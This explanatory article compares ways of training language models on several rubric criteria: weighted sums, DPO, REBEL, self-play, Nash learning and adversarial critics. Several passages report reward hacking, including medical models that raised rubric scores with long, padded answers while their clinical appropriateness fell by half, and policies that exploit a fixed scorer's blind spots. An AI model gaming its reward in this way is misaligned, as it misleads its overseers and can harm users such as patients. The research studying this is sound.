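# Training language models on several rubric criteria: single-player updates and two-player adversarial training compared

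## What does it mean to train on several criteria, and who are the players?

A language model learns most of what it can do by predicting text. Its developers then train it further to adjust how it answers. The model writes responses to prompts, people or other models judge them, and a training procedure makes the highly rated responses more likely. Often the judges give one verdict on the whole response. In training on several criteria, they judge it against a list of separate requirements, and the developers have to decide how to treat a response that does well on one requirement and badly on another.

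Some methods train only one model. *Back to Blackwell* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) introduced one such algorithm, PROSPER. Other methods also train a second model to look for failures in the first, as in *RLAC* (reinforcement learning with adversarial critic, 2025).

### One prompt, three criteria, two answers

A rubric is a list of criteria for judging a response, often written for one prompt. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) includes an example in its instructions to a judge. A user asks for a vegan meat substitute for someone allergic to soy and gluten. The answer should be a single sentence, with an explanation that is both factually detailed and funny. A rubric for this prompt could have three items: the food contains no soy or gluten, the explanation gives factual detail, and the explanation is funny.

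One candidate answer recommends mushrooms because they brown well, contain no soy or gluten, and are rich in the glutamates that give umami flavour. A funnier answer recommends them because they make you wonder how a dead animal could ever compare. In the judge's instructions, the first answer scores 100 out of 100 for factual detail, despite ending with a weak joke, and the second scores 0.

The model under training is called the policy. For a prompt x, it gives each possible response y a probability π(y | x), and training shifts probability from some responses to others. Developers usually limit this shift by penalising the policy's distance from a frozen reference policy π_ref, which is typically the policy as it stood at the start of training. The usual measure is the KL divergence, which is the average of log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) over responses that the policy writes. It is zero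 when the two models agree. Suppose only the two mushroom answers existed and the reference policy wrote each half the time. A policy that wrote the factual one 80% of the time would have a KL divergence of 0.8 ln 1.6 + 0.2 ln 0.4, or about 0.19. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. A learned scorer is accurate only on responses like those it learned from, and without a penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

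A pointwise judge reads one response and returns a score. Viswanathan and colleagues prompt a large model to score the response from 0 to 100 on each criterion, and they average 25 such scores to reduce noise. If a requirement is exact enough for a program to test, such as whether the letter R appears at least three times, they also run the program. A validator is an external check, such as this program, that decides whether a response meets a stated criterion.

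A pairwise judge compares two responses and reports which is better. Zhang and colleagues rewrote the same instructions for this purpose. For each criterion, their judge gives a whole-number score from 0 (the first response is much worse) to 4 (much better), with 2 for a tie. Pairwise judges tend to favour one position in the prompt, so the researchers show each pair in both orders and average the results.

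Pointwise scores can always be turned into a pairwise preference, since the response with the higher total wins. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a pairwise preference can't be turned back into scores, because knowing only that the factual answer won overall doesn't reveal that it lost on humour. A pairwise judge keeps this detail if it compares the responses on one criterion at a time. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) takes that approach and supports it with an informal calculation. With K equally weighted criteria, one overall comparison carries roughly 1/K² as much information about the gap on a given criterion as a comparison on that criterion alone, or about a ninth for the three criteria in the mushroom rubric.

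### From judgments to an update

An update rule uses judgments to change a model's parameters. Each of the three rules below balances scoring high against staying close to an earlier policy.

Reinforcement learning needs one number per response. The standard way to get it from a rubric is to multiply the score on each criterion by a weight and add up the results (Shan and Shao, 2026, *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*). *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses yes-or-no checks and divides the weighted sum by the total weight. An essential criterion weighs 1.0, an important one 0.7 and an optional one 0.3. If the allergy criterion is essential, detail is important and humour is optional, the factual answer earns (1.0 + 0.7) / 2.0 = 0.85 and the funny one (1.0 + 0.3) / 2.0 = 0.65. Training maximises the average score minus β times the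 KL divergence from the reference policy, so a larger β keeps the policy closer to the reference. The policy writes several responses to each prompt, 16 in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues. Their optimiser, GRPO, raises the probability of responses that score above the group's average and lowers that of the rest. An older optimiser, PPO, trains an additional network to predict the expected score.

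Direct preference optimisation (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, needs only pairs of a chosen and a rejected response. It starts from a known fact about the objective just described. The best policy multiplies each response's reference probability by exp(r/β), where r is the score, and then divides by a constant so that the probabilities add up to one. With β = 0.1, the gap of 0.20 between the mushroom answers multiplies the odds of the factual one by e², about 7.4. Nobody can compute the constant for a real model, because it sums over every possible response, but it is the same for all responses to a prompt and cancels when one compares two of them. Write ρ(y) for log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)), which measures how far training has raised a response above its reference probability. DPO minimises

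−log σ( β (ρ(chosen) − ρ(rejected)) ),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. At the start both values of ρ are zero and the loss is log 2. It falls as the chosen response gains on the rejected one, and the pairs that the policy currently ranks most wrongly have the most influence. The loss contains no separate KL term because, as *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) explains, the reference policy inside ρ already imposes the constraint. To obtain pairs from a rubric, Viswanathan and colleagues sample two responses to each prompt, compute the weighted average for both and label the higher one as chosen. They train on the 40% of pairs that differ most on at least one criterion. Only the order within a pair reaches the policy: 0.85 against 0.65 gives the same training example as 0.85 against 0.05.

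The size of the gap does count in the rule that Gao, Chang and colleagues (2024), in *REBEL*, proposed. In each round the current policy writes one response, a second comes from the same policy or from a fixed dataset, and a scorer rates both. The procedure then fits the new parameters by least squares, so that

(1/η) (ρ_t(y) − ρ_t(y′)) comes close to r(y) − r(y′).

Here ρ_t measures the change since the start of the round instead of the change from a fixed reference policy, and η is a step size. With η = 1 and even odds at the start, the gap of 0.20 moves the factual answer to about 55%, and a gap of 0.80 would move it to 69%. So REBEL has a definite target for each pair, whereas the DPO loss keeps falling as the gap between the two responses widens. This makes REBEL sensitive to the scale of the scores: if a judge doubles every score, the step doubles too.

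Developers can swap one of these rules for another without changing what they are training the policy to do. Zhang and colleagues rebuilt the checklist method of Viswanathan and colleagues with REBEL in place of DPO to compare it fairly with PROSPER. *RLAC* uses DPO, but its framework could also use PPO or GRPO. The methods differ more in where the judgments come from, particularly in what the policy has to beat.

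### Players and trained models

A pointwise score depends on one response alone, but with a pairwise judge, whether the factual mushroom answer counts as good depends on the answer it is compared with. With such a judge, one way to state the goal is as a game in which one player picks a policy, another picks something to test it against, and the payoff depends on both choices.

The word "player" can mean either a party in the game that defines the goal or a model whose parameters change during training. *A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) uses both meanings. It defines its goal as a contest between two policies, and it has a section titled "One Player is All You Need for RLHF". These are consistent because the game has two sides but only one policy needs training.

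Weighted-sum training, such as that of Gunjal and colleagues, has one model and no opponent, so the two counts agree. In the self-play of Swamy and colleagues, one policy produces several outputs, a judge compares them, and each output's share of wins becomes its reward. PROSPER's objective has three players: a learner, a chooser of criteria that looks for the learner's weakest point, and a comparison policy that is penalized for moving away from the reference policy. PROSPER calculates the last two players' choices directly, so it trains only the learner. In RLAC, a generator writes a response and a critic, a second language model, names a criterion that the response probably fails. A validator checks whether the response fails it, and both models learn from the result.

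| Approach | Players in the game that defines the goal | Trained models | Where the opposition comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted-sum rubric training | 1: the policy | 1 | There is none |
| Self-play | 2: the policy and a rival policy | 1 | The policy's own responses |
| PROSPER | 3: learner, chooser of criteria, comparison policy | 1 | A calculation from the judge's comparisons with reference responses |
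| RLAC | 2: generator and critic | 2 | A second language model with its own parameters |

Two-player adversarial training, in the sense that applies to RLAC, requires a second model that gains when the first one loses. The count of trained models therefore leaves out helpers. PPO also trains an additional network called a "critic", but it only predicts the policy's score and gets no reward when the policy fails. Some of the methods that Shan and Shao survey update the rubrics, or the model that writes them, as the policy improves, but this does not create an opponent either.

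PROSPER and RLAC both focus training on the criterion on which a response does worst, but they find it differently. A rubric for one prompt is usually short, so PROSPER can check every item. RLAC addresses tasks where the list of criteria is endless or impractical to check in full, such as all the inputs on which a program might crash, so it uses a trained critic to search for the worst one.

Training more models takes more memory. A trained model needs more than a frozen one because the optimiser stores gradients and running averages for every parameter. Gao and colleagues note that PPO already needs four models in memory at once: the policy, the reference policy, the value-predicting network and a reward model that supplies the scores. Swamy and colleagues observe that even storing two policies may be difficult at current model sizes. RLAC uses four language models: the generator, the critic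 and a frozen reference for each. They do not all have to be in memory at once, since the generator and the critic update in separate steps. Zhang and colleagues likewise run generation, judging and optimisation as separate phases. Separating the steps saves memory but adds time for loading and unloading models.

Stability is more contested. With a fixed pointwise scorer and one trained model, the training target stays the same. When two models train against each other, every improvement in one changes the other's task, and Swamy and colleagues cite the notorious instability of such training as a reason to avoid it. In self-play, the target still moves because the policy faces a new opponent after every update, but that opponent is always exactly as strong as the policy. However, a policy trained against a fixed scorer can learn to exploit the scorer's blind spots, raising its score without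 getting any better, which is known as reward hacking. *RLAC* therefore trains a second model as a critic, which can adapt as the policy changes.

The methods differ in how many judgments they need. In the mushroom example, with two responses and three criteria, a pointwise judge gives six scores, before any repetition to reduce noise. A pairwise judge makes three comparisons, or six if it sees both orders. With eight responses, a pointwise judge gives 24 scores, but comparing every pair once on each criterion takes 84 comparisons. A critic like the one in RLAC would name one criterion per response, so the validator would make eight checks however long the rubric is. However, running the critic takes additional compute, as does training it, which requires further proposals and checks.

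## What is lost when the criteria are added into one score?

The usual rubric reward is a weighted average of the scores on K criteria:

r(x, y) = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + w_K c_K) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_K).

Here c_k is the score of response y on criterion k, and w_k is the weight of that criterion. The average doesn't show which criteria a response failed, so a response can make up for a serious failure by passing several minor criteria. If the judge compares responses instead of scoring them, the combined comparisons can form a cycle, in which every response loses to some other one.

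### How two methods compute the score

Gunjal and colleagues have a language model write 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, guided by a reference answer. The model also labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. Pitfall criteria cover common errors but are worded positively ("The response avoids misinformation"), so a response earns the criterion's weight of 0.9 by avoiding the error.

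The researchers also tried a version without the formula, in which the judge reads the whole rubric, including the labels, and gives the response a single rating from 1 to 10. This version had the best results overall. The researchers think fixed weights are easier to interpret but are hard to tune and can be brittle.

In RL from Checklist Feedback (RLCF), the method of *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, four models of different sizes answer the prompt. A larger model lists the ways such answers can fail, which become the criteria, and rates each item's importance from 0 to 100. The item's score c_k is the judge's averaged score. If a program also tests the item, c_k is the mean of that score and the program's 0 or 100.

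The resulting weights can be fairly even. One five-item checklist, for a question about how dyspraxia affects incident command in the fire service, gives a weight of 100 to explaining the effect at all and 75 to being concise. The five weights add up to 420, so answering the question accounts for less than a quarter of the score.

Viswanathan and colleagues define a checklist so that a response is acceptable only if it satisfies every item. An average score can be high even when a response fails an item, but averaging did no visible harm in their experiments. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and tested it on FollowBench, a benchmark whose instructions each contain several constraints. The average share of constraints met rose from 82.6% to 84.4%, and the share of responses that met all their constraints rose from 71.4% to 75.3%.

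### When minor criteria outweigh a critical one

The user in the earlier example wants a vegan meat substitute and is allergic to soy and gluten. The rubric might include the essential allergy criterion (weight 1.0), factual detail (0.7), humour (0.3) and another optional criterion, a cooking tip (0.3). One response recommends seitan, with good detail, a joke and a tip. Seitan is wheat gluten, so the response fails the allergy criterion, but it passes the rest and earns 1.3 / 2.3 = 0.57. Another response says only "Try mushrooms." It is safe but earns just 1.0 / 2.3 = 0.43, so training would favour the response that recommends seitan.

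A larger weight on the allergy criterion would solve this case. But to rule out such results altogether, that weight has to exceed the sum of all the other weights. It would need to be above 1.3 with four criteria, and above 5.7 in a rubric with one essential and 19 optional criteria.

The formula also gives the policy an incentive to pursue easy points. Raising the chance of passing criterion k by ten percentage points adds 0.1 × w_k / (sum of weights) to the expected reward, regardless of the other criteria. If the right medical decision is hard to learn, the policy can gain the same amount by adding a reminder to drink water, provided the two criteria have equal weight.

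*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured how adding criteria into one score affects medical advice. The researchers used GRPO to train two Qwen3 models, with 4 and 8 billion parameters, on medical rubrics. They tested the models on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria from physicians, and recorded two scores. Coverage is the usual HealthBench score, a weighted sum over criteria specific to each conversation, much like the reward in training. Appropriateness uses separate criteria that physicians had agreed on and that were not used in training. One of these is whether the response states an emergency referral clearly instead of burying it in text.

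Training raised the smaller model's coverage from 26.6 to 32.1, but lowered its appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0 and made its responses about four times as long. The trained model answered the message "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. Two other language models compared answers without seeing any rubric, and chose the untrained model's answer in 66% and 94% of the pairs on which they reached a stable verdict.

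The incentive was visible before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and rescored them. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by 0.9, about as much as paraphrasing changed it.

They then retrained the smaller model several times, changing one thing at a time:

| Training reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
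|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria at triple weight | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

In the all-or-nothing version, a response receives a group's weight only if it meets every criterion in the group. Improving on one criterion then raises the expected score in proportion to the chance that the response meets the others. ProRubric, the researchers' own method, sorts a checklist into two to five such groups, rewrites each as a short description, and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that fails the group whatever else it contains.

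Regrouping the criteria without rewording them recovered 8.9 of the 28.1 points that the weighted sum had lost, which is good evidence that the addition itself causes part of the loss. Tripling the weights of the critical criteria had no effect, perhaps because the increase was too small. The researchers tagged only 13.5% of criteria as critical, so if all criteria had started with equal weights, the critical ones would still have carried less than half of the total after the change.

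No version came close to the untrained model's score of 54.1. The group scores are still added together, so extra material still raises the reward, and ProRubric's responses are about 9,800 characters long, up from 3,000 before training. A penalty on distance from the reference policy restored appropriateness only when it was strong enough to stop the model from learning.

The effect depends on the rubric. In a test across four domains with a weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing. Many medical criteria can be met by mentioning something, which is easy for the policy. Science criteria often require a derivation, and regrouping their original wording recovered at most 3.2 points. A language model scored appropriateness throughout, but it agreed with physicians nearly as well as they agreed with one another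 (0.62 against 0.65 on a standard measure).

RLCF also uses a weighted average, but its models got better at meeting all their constraints at once. This is probably because RLCF optimizes the score much less strongly. It trains on a fixed set of response pairs, whereas GRPO keeps sampling from the changing policy and rewards each new way of collecting points. The medical experiments had a result consistent with this explanation. Fine-tuning the model to imitate responses that had each scored best of six on a rubric, without reinforcement learning, raised appropriateness to 66.3. RLCF's developers did see an early warning, though, when some of their first models wrote an overview of the response instead of the response itself. They added a criterion to every checklist, with the maximum weight, that asks for a direct answer without off-topic material.

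### Repairs that keep a single policy

Developers can weaken compensation between criteria without an opponent by changing the weights during training. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (Lan, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) sorts all criteria into five classes: completeness, accuracy, instruction following, context awareness and communication quality. In each pass through the data, the reward is the weighted average over one class alone, so a response can't offset an inaccuracy with completeness during the accuracy pass.

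They trained on 4,000 HealthBench conversations and tested on the remaining 1,000. On a scale from 0 to 1, the alternating policies scored higher at all four model sizes:

| Model | Weighted sum | Alternating |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.556 | 0.576 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.690 | 0.716 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.750 | 0.761 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.762 | 0.788 |

The order of the classes matters about as much as alternating between them does. Lan and colleagues chose each next class by running short trials on part of the data. With the 4-billion-parameter model, trials on 30% of the data raised the score to 0.746, from an average of 0.712 over random orders, and took about 30% more time. The search happened to use each class exactly three times, so only the order differed.

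Their explanation is that averaging shrinks the differences between responses' rewards. They prove that a weighted average of several class scores varies less than each score if the scores have equal variance and are not perfectly correlated. Among 16 responses to the same prompt, the combined reward had a variance of 0.10, against 0.16 to 0.20 for the separate classes. This explanation is incomplete, because GRPO in their setup divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation, which cancels out a uniform shrinking of the differences. The shrinking would matter only if it made the differences harder to tell from the judge's noise.

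It is also unclear whether alternating reduces compensation. The test score is HealthBench's own rubric score, and in the medical experiments above, that kind of score rose while appropriateness fell by half. The results show that alternating is a better way to raise the rubric score, but not whether it made critical failures rarer.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Focal Reward*, keep all the criteria in play and shift weight towards those that the policy doesn't yet meet. For each prompt, the policy writes eight responses and a judge scores them on every criterion. The method first ranks the responses with the ordinary weights. It then computes the average score on each criterion, counting the higher-ranked responses more, and divides by the maximum score. The result, P_k, lies between 0 and 1 and measures how far the policy has already satisfied criterion k. The new weight is proportional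 to

w_k (1 − P_k)²,

apart from a small constant that keeps it above zero. A final rescaling leaves the total weight unchanged.

The original mushroom rubric gives the allergy criterion a weight of 1.0, detail 0.7 and humour 0.3. If P is 0.5 for allergies, 0.8 for detail and 0.6 for humour, the new weights are 1.53, 0.17 and 0.29, so the allergy criterion now outweighs the other two together. But the formula measures room for improvement rather than importance. If the policy improves to 0.9 on allergies and falls to 0.3 on humour, humour gets a weight of 1.59 and the allergy criterion 0.11. The allergy weight would rise again if unsafe answers became common, but a rare and dangerous failure may never get much weight.

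Huang and colleagues tested two versions of Focal Reward on three models and six benchmarks. The better of the two beat the best fixed weights in all 18 comparisons, with an average gain of between 1.4 and 2.5 points. The trained policies also passed more of the criteria that had been hard for the untrained model. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on general prompts, the pass rate on hard criteria was 47.4%, against 39.2% with fixed weights, while the pass rate on easy criteria hardly differed. Responses were also about a fifth shorter. Continual adjustment seems to be essential, because the average fell to about the level of ordinary fixed weights when the researchers computed the new weights once and froze them.

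Huang and colleagues also tested two harsher rules, one that concentrates the reward on the lowest-scoring criterion and one that lets certain criteria veto the reward. Both did worse on average than fixed weights at every model size, by about 3 to 5 points. The medical experiments suggest a reason. When the researchers merged a whole rubric into one all-or-nothing criterion, appropriateness was as high as with ProRubric, but in about two thirds of cases all eight responses to a prompt got the same reward. Such a group gives GRPO no training signal, so a rule that prevents compensation still has to distinguish between responses that all fall short.

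### How preferences form a cycle

Suppose three responses A, B and C are ranked as follows on three equally important criteria:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criterion 1 | A | B | C |
| Criterion 2 | B | C | A |
| Criterion 3 | C | A | B |

Response A is better than B on criteria 1 and 3, B is better than C on criteria 1 and 2, and C is better than A on criteria 2 and 3. A judge who decides each pair by a majority of criteria therefore prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, although the ranking on each criterion is consistent. Whichever response the policy produces, another is better on two of the three criteria. Unequal weights don't prevent this cycle unless one criterion carries at least half of the total weight.

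A fixed weighted sum of pointwise scores can't produce such a cycle because each response has one total, and if A's total exceeds B's and B's exceeds C's, then A's exceeds C's. If a first place earns 3 points, a second 2 and a third 1, all three responses total 6 with equal weights of 1. With weights of 1.0, 0.7 and 0.3, B comes first with 4.4, ahead of A with 4.3 and C with 3.3. The sum always yields an order, possibly with ties, but that order may depend heavily on weights that someone more or less guessed.

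If each item's score and weight are fixed, adding them can't produce intransitive preferences. Zhang and colleagues write that RLCF's way of combining item scores "can lead to intransitivity", but that could happen only if the judge rescored a response for every comparison and noise changed its total from one pair to the next. The risk comes from pairwise judgments, because a verdict on each pair drops the margins that a sum would have included.

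When preferences form a cycle, a training method has no consistent target. DPO, for example, raises the chosen response in each pair relative to the rejected one. If the data contain the pairs A over B, B over C and C over A equally often, the loss is lowest when training raises all three responses by the same amount, so the policy learns no preference among them. If the data include only the first two pairs, training with the same loss ranks A highest, even though the judge prefers C to A.

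### How often judges' preferences cycle

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, looked for cycles in preferences on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers to a wide range of instructions. They chose four sets of three models and had a judge compare the three answers to each instruction in pairs, showing it each pair in both orders. They then counted the instructions on which the judge's preferences were inconsistent.

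With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, between 4.0% and 8.5% of instructions produced inconsistent preferences, and the rate was highest when the three models were about equally good. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, it was between 20.9% and 22.9% for every set. On this measure, GPT-3.5-Turbo did little better than a judge that tossed a coin for each pair, which would produce a cycle 25% of the time because two of the eight possible outcomes are cycles. Both judges are old, and a newer model may well be more consistent.

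Part of the inconsistency comes from position bias. For GPT-3.5-Turbo, more than 96% of instructions had at least one pair of answers whose verdict changed with their order. Showing GPT-4-Turbo both orders, instead of picking one at random, reduced its inconsistency by 17% to 44%. Some cycles remained even where the order made no difference. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge has unstated criteria and that answers of similar quality can form a rock-paper-scissors cycle, as in the table above.

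Better prompts did not help much. Giving the judge a checklist slightly reduced the cycles. Asking it to reason step by step reduced position bias but increased the cycles, and allowing ties made both problems worse. *ELSPR* (2025) also describes the gains from prompting as limited, and proposes cleaning the data used to train judges instead.

Few of these cycles remain after averaging over many instructions. Xu and colleagues found no three models among 20 whose overall win rates formed a cycle. Cycles are therefore less of a concern for leaderboards than for training, where the policy learns from comparisons on individual prompts.

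Zhang and colleagues measured cycles in a setting close to PROSPER's training. They took 100 held-out prompts from the RLCF dataset, sampled several responses to each from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and had their judge, Qwen3-14B, compare them. They counted the prompts on which the preferences contained a cycle of any length, and the prompts with no Condorcet winner (a response that the judge prefers to every other). The two counts can differ because a prompt with a cycle among its weaker responses may still have a Condorcet winner.

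Cycles and missing winners were both frequent once there were enough responses. This is partly because a single cycle is enough for a prompt to count, and eight responses form 56 groups of three, while three responses form only one. The judge was more consistent when it compared responses on one checklist item at a time than when it gave one overall verdict on the whole checklist, but separate comparisons didn't eliminate either problem.

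This is in some tension with the results on compensation, where one overall rating beat the sum of separate checks. But those were pointwise ratings, which can't form a cycle. A pairwise judge giving an overall verdict has to trade criteria off against each other, and it may do so differently for each pair, so its verdicts can form a cycle.

Judging the items separately removes only some of the cycles. Zhang and colleagues looked for cycles within each item and averaged the results over items. By this measure, the example of A, B and C would have no cycles, because each criterion ranks the responses consistently and the cycle appears only when someone combines the three verdicts into one.

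## Why is one trained policy enough when there is a single criterion?

With a single criterion, the judge gives one verdict on each pair of responses, even if it weighs several qualities to reach it. These verdicts can form a cycle in which the judge prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. A policy that always writes one of these responses loses to a policy that always writes the one preferred to it, but a policy that varies its responses can do better. The best mixture of responses is the solution to a game between two policies. Because the two sides of this game are interchangeable, developers can find that mixture by training only one policy.

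### The preference game and its winner

Write P(y ≻ y′) for the probability that the judge prefers response y to response y′. For any pair,

P(y ≻ y′) + P(y′ ≻ y) = 1,

so a response has a win rate of one half against itself. One policy's win rate against another, P(π ≻ π′), is the average over the responses that the two policies write. In the preference game, one player picks π, the other picks π′, and each receives its win rate as its payoff. The safest choice is the policy with the best worst case:

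π* = arg max over π of [ min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′) ].

Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues named this policy the von Neumann winner in *Contextual Dueling Bandits* (2015) and showed that one always exists. A player who moves second can secure a win rate of one half by copying the opponent. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, the order of moves makes no difference if the players can randomise, so a player who moves first can also secure one half, whatever the opponent does.

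The von Neumann winner for A, B and C writes each response a third of the time, as in rock-paper-scissors. Against a policy that always writes A, it ties when it writes A, loses when it writes B and wins when it writes C, so its win rate is one half, counting a tie as half a win. The same holds against B, against C and so against any mixture of them. Any other mixture loses more than half the time to some opponent. For example, if a policy writes A half the time and B and C a quarter each, an opponent that always writes C beats it 62.5% of the time.

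The mixture shifts when some preferences are stronger than others. In an example from Swamy and colleagues, the judge prefers A to B only 70% of the time, but always prefers B to C and C to A. The von Neumann winner writes A and B 5/12 of the time each and C 1/6 of the time. A scorer fitted to the same comparisons would rank the responses by total wins, with B first, C second and A last. A policy that started with equal probabilities for all three and trained on those scores would write A least, although A is one of the two responses the von Neumann winner writes most. Swamy and colleagues use this example to prove that neither training on a learned score nor DPO reaches the von Neumann winner in general.

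If one response beats all the others, the von Neumann winner always writes that response, so the game changes the answer only when no such response exists. Dudík and colleagues prefer the von Neumann winner to simpler rules, such as picking the response with the highest average win rate, because duplicates can't distort it. Suppose the candidates are B, C and two paraphrases of A. C now has the highest average win rate because it beats A twice, but the von Neumann winner still gives the two paraphrases a combined probability of one third. This matters for language models because they can phrase the same answer in many ways.

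The guarantee is about averages, however. A user sees one response at a time, and in a cycle each response still loses to another.

### Training two policies against each other

The traditional way to solve the game is dueling, in which two learners improve by competing. It comes from research on search engines, where users' choices between two rankings are more reliable than absolute ratings. Dudík and colleagues ran two independent copies of a learning algorithm against each other. For language models, two policies would each write a response, the judge would pick one, and each policy would learn from its win or loss.

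In theory, the average policies of two dueling learners approach a von Neumann winner if both learners have "no regret", meaning that over many rounds each does almost as well as the best fixed choice in hindsight. But a neural network can't adjust the probability of each response separately, because making one response more likely also changes the probabilities of others. If one network gets ahead, the other may lose nearly every comparison and learn little about which of its responses are better. Swamy and colleagues suggest that this instability, along with the memory needed for two large models, explains why dueling has had little practical use.

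### Why the two copies never differ

Suppose both policies start by writing A half the time and B and C a quarter each. Against this mixture, A wins 50% of the time, B 37.5% and C 62.5%. Each player calculates these win rates from the other's policy, and since the policies are the same, both get the same figures. If they also use the same learning rule, both raise the probability of C and lower that of B by the same amounts, so their policies are still identical at the start of the next round.

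Swamy and colleagues prove this for any preferences. They rescale the win rate to a payoff f(y, y′) = 2P(y ≻ y′) − 1, which runs from −1 to 1. Swapping the two responses flips its sign, a property known as antisymmetry. Let p and q be the two players' policies in some round. If a player had used a policy s instead, its loss would have been

- −f(s, q) for the first player
- f(p, s) for the second player.

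The second loss equals −f(s, p) by antisymmetry, which is the first player's loss when p and q are the same. Two players that start with the same policy and use the same learning rule therefore make the same updates and stay identical, so a single policy can train against its own current version instead. The average of its policies over all rounds approaches a von Neumann winner, as it would with two players.

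The argument depends on antisymmetry, which means that the judge's verdicts on the two orders of a pair add up to one. A judge with position bias doesn't satisfy this, but averaging over both orders restores it by construction.

The basic proof also assumes that the players know their exact win rates. Real training can only estimate these from a sample of comparisons, and two copies that used separate samples would diverge. Swamy and colleagues extend the proof by giving both copies the same estimate from the same comparison, which keeps them identical.

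Removing the second copy prevents one learner from getting ahead of the other, but the policy can still cycle. In the example, as C becomes more common, B becomes a better choice because it beats C, and then A does because it beats B. The current policy can keep cycling while its average over time settles at one third each.

### Win rate as the reward

The policy writes several responses to the same prompt, and the reward for each is its average payoff against the others. Suppose it writes A twice, B once and C once. C beats both copies of A and loses to B, so its reward is (1 + 1 − 1) / 3 = 1/3. Each A gets 0, and B gets −1/3. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO then trains the policy on these rewards.

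This reward, unlike a pointwise score, depends on what else the policy writes. C earns a high reward here only because A is common. If the policy wrote mostly C, C would earn less.

Swamy and colleagues tested their method, SPO (self-play preference optimisation), on small choice problems and simulated robots, not on language models. When preferences among three options formed a cycle, SPO found the von Neumann winner almost exactly, while training with a learned reward model usually settled on a single option. In another test, a four-legged robot moved around a plane, and each position lost to positions slightly further round a circle. The ideal policy would spread its final positions evenly over all directions. The robot achieved this only on average, by sweeping round in full circles over the course of training.

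SPO did less well with noisy judgments. When the researchers flipped some preferences at random, SPO matched the reward model on some tasks but was noticeably worse on others. A learned reward model averages out some of the noise, and SPO doesn't have one.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) had already applied the preference game to language models. The title refers to the Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by deviating alone. In the preference game, if both players use the same von Neumann winner, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium.

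One argument for the game is that it handles disagreement between people better. Suppose three groups of people compare responses A, B and C, and each group has a strict preference about only one pair. The first group prefers B to A, the second prefers A to C, and the third prefers C to B. If the groups make up 32%, 34% and 34% of the population, a policy that maximises a learned score, without a penalty for moving away from the reference policy, always writes A. If the shares change to 34%, 33% and 33%, it always writes B. The game's solution changes only slightly, from writing A, B and C with probabilities of 34%, 34% and 32% to 33%, 33% and 34%.

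Munos and colleagues also subtract the usual penalty for each player's KL divergence from the reference policy. Both players face the same penalty, so they remain interchangeable and one trained policy is still enough. But they found that a policy's current version may not be its best opponent. Their opponent is a blend whose probabilities are proportional to

π(y)^(1−β) · π_ref(y)^β.

With β = 0, the policy plays against itself, and with β = 1 it plays against the frozen reference policy. Munos and colleagues trained models to summarise text and had a larger model, PaLM 2 Large, compare the summaries. The policy trained with β = 0.125 beat the pure self-play policy 59% of the time and the one trained against the reference policy 84% of the time. It also beat a policy trained on a learned reward 60% of the time, while the pure self-play policy did so 49% of the time. The researchers caution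 that these results don't fairly compare game-based training with reward-based training, because the two approaches learned from different models of human preference and they did little tuning.

### SPPO: a target for each response

Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, replaced reinforcement learning with a regression. Their method, SPPO, starts from a classic no-regret rule:

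π_new(y) = π(y) · exp(η w(y)) / Z.

Here w(y) is the win rate of response y against the current policy, η is a step size, and Z makes the probabilities add up to one. With η = 1, the rule changes the mixture from 50% A, 25% B and 25% C to 49.8% A, 22.0% B and 28.2% C.

Nobody can compute Z for a language model. DPO and REBEL cancel it by comparing two responses, whereas SPPO replaces log Z with η/2, its exact value when every response ties. In the example, log Z is 0.504 and the approximation is 0.5. The procedure then fits the new policy by least squares, so that for each response

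log(π_new(y) / π(y)) comes close to η (w(y) − 1/2).

SPPO gives each response its own target, which raises the response's probability if it wins more than half its comparisons, lowers it if it wins less than half, and leaves it unchanged if it wins exactly half. DPO constrains only the gap between the chosen and rejected responses, so it can widen the gap by lowering the rejected response's probability without raising the chosen one's.

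These targets were not realistic in the experiments, where η was 1,000. A win rate of 62.5% then requires multiplying a response's probability by e¹²⁵, which a short training run is unlikely to achieve, and η/2 is no longer a good approximation when win rates differ this much. The direction of the update still holds, because at the start of each round the loss pushes every response up or down in proportion to w(y) − 1/2. This is much the same as using the win rate as a reward, and Wu and colleagues point out the connection to reinforcement learning.

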